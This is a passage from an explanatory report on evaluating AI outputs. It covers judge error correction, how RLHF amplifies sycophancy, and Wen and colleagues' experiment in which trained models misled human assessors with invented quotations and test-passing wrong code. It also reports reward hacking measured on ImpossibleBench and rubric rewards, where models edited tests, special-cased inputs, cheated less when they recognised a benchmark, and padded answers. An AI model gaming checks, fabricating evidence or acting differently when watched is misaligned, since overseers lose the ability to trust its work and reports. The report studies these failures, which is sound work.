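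Several judges voting together run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

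The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, about the same as its best member (71.8%). Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be defensible readings, since people disagreed on many of the items. But the panel did no better at choosing between two responses, where its nine judges were worth 2.0 independent votes.

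More recent AI judges can still make the same errors as each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one decision model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them. Asking a second model is therefore least useful for catching high-confidence errors, which most need a second opinion.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

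The formula that recovers the share of correct outputs from an assessor's approval rate also works for model judges. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Written with the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false negative rate, it becomes:

true accuracy = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

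If a judge approves 65% of outputs and has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%, then:

(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

As with any assessor, this assumes that the human labels are accurate, that the judge accepts correct outputs more often than incorrect ones, and that its error rates are the same on the labelled sample and the outputs being measured. But Lee and colleagues show that the sample does not need the same share of correct outputs as the full set, so evaluators can collect extra incorrect outputs to measure the false positive rate more precisely.

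A sample of about 200 labelled outputs is a reasonable starting point. If half are correct and the judge grades 1,000 further outputs, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either side of the 60% estimate. But people could get an equally narrow interval without a judge by labelling 200 randomly chosen outputs and using the share they mark correct.

With the same number of human labels, adding a judge narrows the interval only if the judge is accurate enough. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, and grades an unlimited number of them, must be right at least 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, when half of the outputs are correct. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on preference votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met their condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

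### Using one correction for two models

Evaluators save more work if they measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them to correct its scores for every model they test, but the corrected scores can be badly wrong. On a set of biology questions in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower, and correcting the scores with reused error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

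The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its true and false positive rates differed by 0.38 for Qwen but by only 0.09 for Gemma. When both models share one set of error rates, the formula divides the measured difference by the gap between those rates. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's 0.38 gives about −33, so the correction enlarged an error it should have removed. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, which would have looked like firm evidence for the wrong model.

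Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and uses the judge only to adjust it. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's error rates separately for each model, with intervals, and check whether the rates differ before applying the same correction to every model. This check can miss problems. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates did not differ clearly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points.

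## What happens to human judgement when a model is trained to win approval?

An assessor's error rates depend on whose outputs they judge. Fiedler's comparison of two models showed this for a model acting as the judge. Training a model on people's approval can raise those people's error rates, because it rewards every output they accept, including the wrong ones.

### How training finds the blind spots

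Suppose that raters comparing medical answers like to see a study cited but rarely look it up.

1. The raters prefer answers with citations, whether or not the cited studies exist.
2. The reward model learns from those choices and gives a higher score to any answer with a citation.
3. The language model writes many answers during training. An invented citation scores as well as a real one and takes no knowledge to produce, so invented citations become more common.
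4. The developers ask similar raters to judge the new model. These raters see more citations, still don't look them up, and approve more answers.

This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. The final evaluation doesn't reveal the problem because it has the same blind spot as the training, although a rater who looked up the studies would quickly notice it.

A small bias among raters can become a large one in the model. RLHF usually raises the reward while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of such training, in which each response's new probability is proportional to:

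old probability × e^(s × reward)

Let s be the strength of the training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If raters choose the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons, a standard reward model gives it a score about 0.41 higher, which is ln(0.6/0.4). Each unit of s then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, or divides them by 1.5 if raters choose the agreeing response in only 40% of comparisons.

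| Strength of training, s | Model agrees, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Model agrees, if raters prefer agreement 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

The example assumes that raters like all agreeing responses equally, but it still shows why a model can end up far more one-sided than the people who trained it.

### When the reward model stops predicting approval

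Training can also produce outputs that the reward model overrates and people dislike. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model. The gold model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

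They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a program returns the one with the highest reward. The change in the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The distance d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 responses. It falls back to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million responses.

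Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where people want longer answers. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it still predicted the results when they tested it on up to 60,000.

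Direct methods of preference training, which adjust the language model without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

More recent work adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with:

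√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, or d². Once K is well above ln M, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Extra data help slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

In all these experiments, a model replaced the human raters, and its score, the gold score, counted as the truth. The curves therefore show how a reward model departs from approval, but they don't measure whether approved answers are correct. If people like certain kinds of wrong answers, the gold score rises as the model produces more of them. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Measuring that effect requires human assessors and questions with known answers.

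### An experiment with human assessors

Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment with two tasks. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and write an argument for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, whose problems have 34 tests on average. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

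The researchers used small open models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, and compared each model before and after RLHF. They tried three rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
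- For programming, the reward was simply whether the program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that assessors wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this was meant to imitate them.

The assessors for the reading task were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. No assessor judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

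The table gives the results for 250 questions per task. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Assessors' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

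Correctness hardly improved. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that reproduces the result. The assessors' error rate rose above 50% in one case, but this is not strictly comparable with random guessing because an answer of "not sure" counted as a rejection.

The assessors took as much care with the model's outputs after RLHF as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the assessors, depending on the reward, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The evidence for programming was weaker, with only ten assessors and a p-value of 0.049.

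A further experiment rewarded models only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the earlier increase.

Correcting an approval rate with assessors' error rates from before the training would therefore greatly overestimate how often the model is right. With the general reward model, if assessors accepted 75% of correct answers, a model that was right half of the time could appear to be right 92% of the time.

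### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked how redirecting money towards open-access journals would affect publishing. The trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The assessor gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other cases, the model quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so checking that the quotation appeared in the text would not have exposed the error.

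The model's arguments also became more consistent after RLHF. Before, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the faulty argument easy to notice. Afterwards, it usually stuck to one answer, and its causal errors were harder to spot.

The programs changed in a similar way, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Assessors found them hard to follow, so they relied on tests instead. But the wrong programs had also become better at passing the kinds of tests people write. In one pair of wrong programs, the version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the original tests, while the later version passed only 26.8%. The assessor noticed the mistake in the first because its structure was clear, but accepted the second after it passed every test the assessor had written.

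Programs can sometimes detect deception from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, which is almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own models, it did little better than guessing.

### Missing text in the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the training was too unusual to reveal much about standard RLHF. They had planned to build on the experiment and reproduced its training result, but noticed that their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then examined the code and found two problems with the reading task.

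The reward model received a question, two possible answers and an argument to score, but not the passage. It therefore could not check the argument against the text or distinguish an invented quotation from a real one.

The code cut the passage to 482 tokens, so the language model saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that the shortened one lacked the information needed to answer in 88.6% of the training cases and 86.4% of the validation cases. A model in this position usually can't earn more reward by finding the right answer, so it can only guess and make the guess sound good.

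They found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable code. They did not expect these problems to explain most of the programming result.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model to see how much the missing text mattered. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from about 49% before RLHF to 72% afterwards. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to near 50%.

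They then shortened the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so it was the full passage that had allowed the model to learn. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original, so the small decline there depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

This rerun covered one of the three set-ups and had no human assessors. Chandna and colleagues defined the effect as reward rising while correctness falls. The original claim would also hold if approval rose while correctness stayed flat, which only people's verdicts can show. The rerun is good evidence that RLHF can improve correctness when the models have the necessary information, but it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

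### The researchers' reply

In a reply included in the critique, Wen and colleagues described their work as a model organism, a simplified system built to study a problem, and said the flaws in its reward were deliberate. They had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long source for every answer, and because earlier research had also used judges without access to the text. They considered truncation common in practice because many developers cannot afford to train on long texts, though the largest companies may be able to.

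They also denied inducing deception on purpose. They had not instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit does not make the result intentional, although they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of poor supervision. Many real raters judge answers without opening the sources, and a reward model trained on their choices inherits that limitation. It is useful to know that arguments optimised for a judge without the text also fooled people who had it.

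It is a weaker defence of the claim to have studied standard RLHF. A developer who wanted good answers about a passage would normally show the passage to the model. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were real. The original paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage but doesn't point out that it is missing, and the paper doesn't mention the truncation. Readers could easily have assumed that the models had the text.

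The critique does little to weaken the programming result, but that result has a different limitation. The reward came from two tests the researchers chose, not from a model trained on human ratings, so the training was closer to training on an automatic check than to ordinary RLHF.

### Sycophancy and the preferences behind it

Sycophancy, or seeking approval in ways people would not want, is easier to study than persuasive argument because researchers can vary what the user believes while keeping the facts the same. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked. Claude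 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user objected to its answer.

The researchers also looked for a cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and used these to predict which response people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

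Another test compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with well-written responses that agreed with the misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing response to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions still chose the agreeing response 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

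Training against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not all. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat the wrong poet's name. During reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated the wrong name more often.

One reason for such mixed results may be that training removes clumsy agreement before it amplifies the convincing kind. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, using ten equally common replies. Raters choose nine of these over a correction 55% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. By the formula above, weak training (s = 0.1) lowers the rate of agreement to 19.7%, mostly by making the absurd reply rarer. Strong training (s = 10) raises it to about 63%. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that whether training raises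 or lowers agreement can depend on how strong the training is.

They also measured how often public reward models favour agreement. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer or objected to an answer, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A reward model can therefore make a language model more truthful overall but less truthful on a substantial minority of questions.

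Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In practice, a program would have to recognise it, and a model trained against that program could learn to exploit its mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

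The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI's checks before release were also misleading. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

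This is the clearest case from a widely used product. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the evidence for releasing the model, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them. But the company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once. It also gave no figures for correctness, so the case does not show whether users became worse at recognising false answers. The new signal came from users reacting to their own conversations. Chandna and colleagues regard this as importantly different from paid raters comparing responses, since a rater has less reason to want agreement with someone else's opinion.

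### Which stage of training is responsible?

Later measurements have made it harder to blame RLHF alone for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of small open models, from the end of pretraining to release. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and measured how much a suggested wrong answer lowered the model's preference for the right one.

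Models that had only been pretrained already gave weight to such suggestions, and gave more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training made the models more confident in their answers, so they changed them less often. Often a suggestion still shifted the probabilities as much as before, but the original answer had a larger lead to overcome. A model that changes its answers less often is therefore not necessarily less influenced by suggestions.

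The results were different when the researchers tested whether models would give in to an objection. After the model answered, they replied that they didn't think the answer was right, without offering a reason or an alternative. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been surest of.

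This tendency first appeared in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses, before any training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest at that stage and preference training reduced it, but in the OLMo 2 family every stage increased it. Human approval could still have played a part, because the people who write or select the examples have preferences, but the study cannot separate that from other causes. The models were tested with short answers and no reasoning, so the study's rates may not apply to the assistants of late 2026.

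*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of misleading language more broadly, reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. On a test of political questions, vague "weasel words" became about 9.8% more frequent and true statements chosen to mislead 4.1% more frequent. This fits the pattern of approval rising for the wrong reasons, but counting misleading phrases does not measure how many people they mislead. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) similarly object that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses.

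### How much is shown for ordinary RLHF?

There is good evidence that RLHF amplifies what raters reward, which sometimes includes agreement with false beliefs. The effect appears in public reward models, in controlled experiments and probably in the GPT-4o update. It does not appear on every question, and preference training can also reduce sycophancy.

There is much less evidence that ordinary RLHF makes people worse at recognising errors. It comes mainly from Wen and colleagues, whose results show that this can happen under poor supervision. The increases of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate should not be taken as estimates for a commercial model. Companies also combine several rewards, including some for correctness, which could make the effect smaller.

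A fair test would give the full text to both the language model and the reward model, then have assessors with limited time judge answers from before and after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues have done the training but not the human study. If people in such a study accepted wrong answers at the same rates as in the original experiment (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), the number they accepted would still fall from about 24 to 20 per 100 questions, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. But they would catch only 8 of the 28 remaining wrong answers, compared with 27 of 51 before training.

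## What is a pass worth when the model was trained on the same kind of check?

Developers can avoid some of the raters' blind spots by rewarding a model for passing an automatic check instead. But every such check accepts some incorrect outputs, which earn the same reward as correct ones during training. If the incorrect outputs are easier to produce, the model will probably learn to produce them.

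### What each reward leaves unpunished

| Reward | What earns it | Errors that cost the model nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People prefer the response | Errors that raters miss or don't mind |
| Matching answer | The final answer equals the reference | Invalid reasoning, lucky guesses, false remarks in the working |
| Passed tests | The program gives the expected results on the test inputs | Faults on other inputs, code written only to fit the tests |
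| Rubric | A judge decides that the response meets the listed criteria | False or useless material that no criterion covers |
| Model judge | The judge gives a good score | Errors the judge doesn't recognise, text that sways it |

Human ratings cover the whole response, though loosely. A rater who notices a false remark in the working can mark the response down, while a program that compares only final answers would miss it. But the program checks those answers much more reliably than a rater does.

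Checks that reject correct outputs distort training too. If a reference answer is wrong, the model gets no reward for the right answer and full reward for matching the reference, so it learns the mistake. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, it rewards the model for guessing the name.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a step reward (or process reward) depends on whether the steps are valid. Suppose a model uses a valid method in 30% of its attempts at a type of problem, reaches the right answer by an invalid trick in 10%, and gets the other 60% wrong. An outcome reward treats the method and the trick alike, so training makes both more common in the same proportion. In the ideal case, the model reaches a perfect score by using the valid method 75% of the time and the trick 25%. On problems where the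 trick fails, the model would be right only 75% of the time. A reliable step reward would not reward the trick, so the valid method would replace it.

But judging the steps reintroduces the errors of human assessors and model judges. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 3% of valid steps and accepts 20% of invalid ones, and a solution earns the reward only if all ten of its steps pass. The reward then goes to 74% of fully valid solutions and 15% of solutions with one invalid step, so it still favors valid solutions but misses about a quarter of them.

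Averaging the step scores is more forgiving but encourages padding. A solution with one invalid step out of ten scores 90%, and adding ten trivial but true steps raises the score to 95%.

Step rewards can also penalize harmless mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found that most errors in solutions with correct answers did not undermine the argument, often because the model had repaired them. A strict step reward would discourage a model from trying an approach, noticing that it fails and starting again. Mang and colleagues propose rubric rewards that score the reasoning as a whole. Developers can also require a matching final answer, so that a persuasive argument for a wrong answer gets no reward.

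### A judge's error rates expire

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias does not average out over many graded responses, as noise tends to, so a model can keep raising its score by producing more of whatever the judge overrates, such as length or agreement with the user. The judge's error rates, measured on the model's earlier outputs, then no longer apply.

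Take the earlier example of a judge that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, and so approves 65% of the outputs of a model that is right 60% of the time. Suppose the developers then train the model on the judge's verdicts. Its accuracy stays the same, but the judge now accepts 35% of its incorrect outputs. The new approval rate is:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 71%

If the developers correct it with the old false positive rate, they get:

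(0.71 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 68%

They would report a gain of 8 percentage points for a model that has not improved. Approval rose by only 6 points, so the correction makes the error larger. The share of accepted outputs that are correct has fallen from 88% to 80%.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

On an ordinary benchmark, it is hard to tell how many passes come from exploiting the check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that difficulty by making the tests contradict the specification. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the "one-off" version of the task changes the expected result to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects 5. A program that follows the specification fails both versions, so any pass means the model violated the specification. The paper calls the pass rate on these tasks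 the cheating rate, which should ideally be 0%.

They used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests of 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that both the developers' fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. The models could read and edit the tests and had several attempts with feedback. The prompt included instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

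GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Some models mainly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that behaved differently when tested. Pass rates were much lower on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

GPT-5 passed 92% of the short, conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt asked it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but only 1% with the strictest prompt. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model flag a task for human attention and stop working had a larger effect, reducing the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

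### From cheating rates to the value of a pass

A 50% cheating rate doesn't mean that half of a model's ordinary passes are false, because on ordinary tasks the model can also succeed honestly. If it solves a share s of the tasks and finds a shortcut on a share h of the rest, the share of its passes that are genuine is:

s / (s + (1 − s) × h)

If h is 50% and a model solves 80% of the tasks, 89% of its passes are genuine. If it solves only 40%, that share falls to 57%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence on a harder benchmark, even if the model's tendency to take shortcuts stays the same.

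*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. About 37% of the passes therefore involved cheating. By the formula above, the models found a shortcut on about 21% of the tasks they did not solve legitimately.

Often the models had searched the internet for published solutions. The answers they found could be correct, so these passes are faulty only if the specification requires the model to work out the solution itself. The basic prompt did not explicitly ban searching for solutions, but the researchers added that ban later. Stricter prompts lowered the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it for four models.

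### Rates for the models of 2026

Later measurements differ in their tasks, prompts and models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on its own set of impossible coding problems (results in *Section 4a*). *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from ImpossibleBench, and *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used both kinds of LiveCodeBench task.

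| Model | Impossible tasks | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own | 45.0%, or 37.5% with a prompt against cheating |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against cheating |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 2.8% |
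| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 1.7% |

Sonnet 5.5's overall rate combines a 43% pass rate on the one-off tasks with 0% on the conflicting ones. Every pass came from a special case it had added for the altered test, and a special case cannot satisfy two tests that contradict each other. Ghosh's set-up also let the models edit the tests, so the 43% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9% from 2025.

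The benchmark's published rates could be too high or too low because altering the tests broke some of the test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Some of the files no longer compiled, for example. Repairing such a file is not obviously cheating, and a model that leaves it alone fails because the file is broken, which is not what the benchmark is meant to test.

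Cheating can also increase without any further training. Liang and colleagues gave models ten legitimate tasks in which a test was out of date and the right fix was to update it. The models kept notes on how to handle such cases. When Claude Opus 4.8 had its notes during the impossible tasks, its cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5 was barely affected. A pass from Opus 4.8 was therefore much weaker evidence of correct work when it had its notes, even though the model and the tests were the same.

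Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating among more capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between cheating and capability in one of its evaluations, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. The other results fit AISI's view better. Sonnet 5.5 cheated more often than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan recorded reward hacking, its term for fooling the scoring system, in 0.8% of scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But none of these comparisons varies only the training reward, so they cannot show how much of the cheating comes from training on checks.

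These rates are weaker evidence about ordinary use when models recognise tests. In a tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a task was part of a benchmark reduced its use of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

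### Do rubric rewards produce better answers?

Rubrics extend automatic rewards to open questions, such as how to treat an illness, where a program cannot compare the final answer with a known correct one. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, in this way on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

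Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. But during training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. For medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65%. The increase is more informative than the level, because a judge that wavers between verdicts will credit some criteria by mistake even if the response hasn't improved. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

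The judge typically gave undeserved credit by accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, inferring a statement that the response had not made, or accepting something on roughly the right topic. For example, if a criterion required both the dose of a medicine and the maximum length of treatment, the judge might accept the dose alone. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

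The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians and was not used in training. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge kept improving until the end of training, reaching a score of 0.316. The one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Rubric training can improve results on an independent, expert-written standard, at least with a good judge. A model still applied the physicians' criteria, however, so the measured improvement depends on its grading.

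In a second, less favourable comparison, leading models judged medical answers from the original model and from the model trained with the better judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The table shows how the judges' scores changed without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

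| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

One likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a warning, while less than 9% required the judge to verify facts or penalised unwanted content. A rubric writer can list ten facts that a good answer should mention, but can't list every false statement an answer might contain. A model can therefore satisfy more criteria and score higher by making more claims, even if some are false. If 10% of its claims are false, expanding an answer from 10 claims to 30 raises the expected number of false claims from one to three.

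The judges without a rubric may have penalized the longer answers too heavily, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not have human experts settle the disagreement. The panel members agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. This agreement supports the panel's verdicts on the criteria, but not necessarily its preference for the shorter answers.

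Models can also earn credit by stating that their answer is correct or meets the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) flagged responses containing such statements and told a model to regrade them without rewarding the statements alone. The average score fell from 0.83. At one stage of training, all eight responses had received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones.

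### Standards withheld from training

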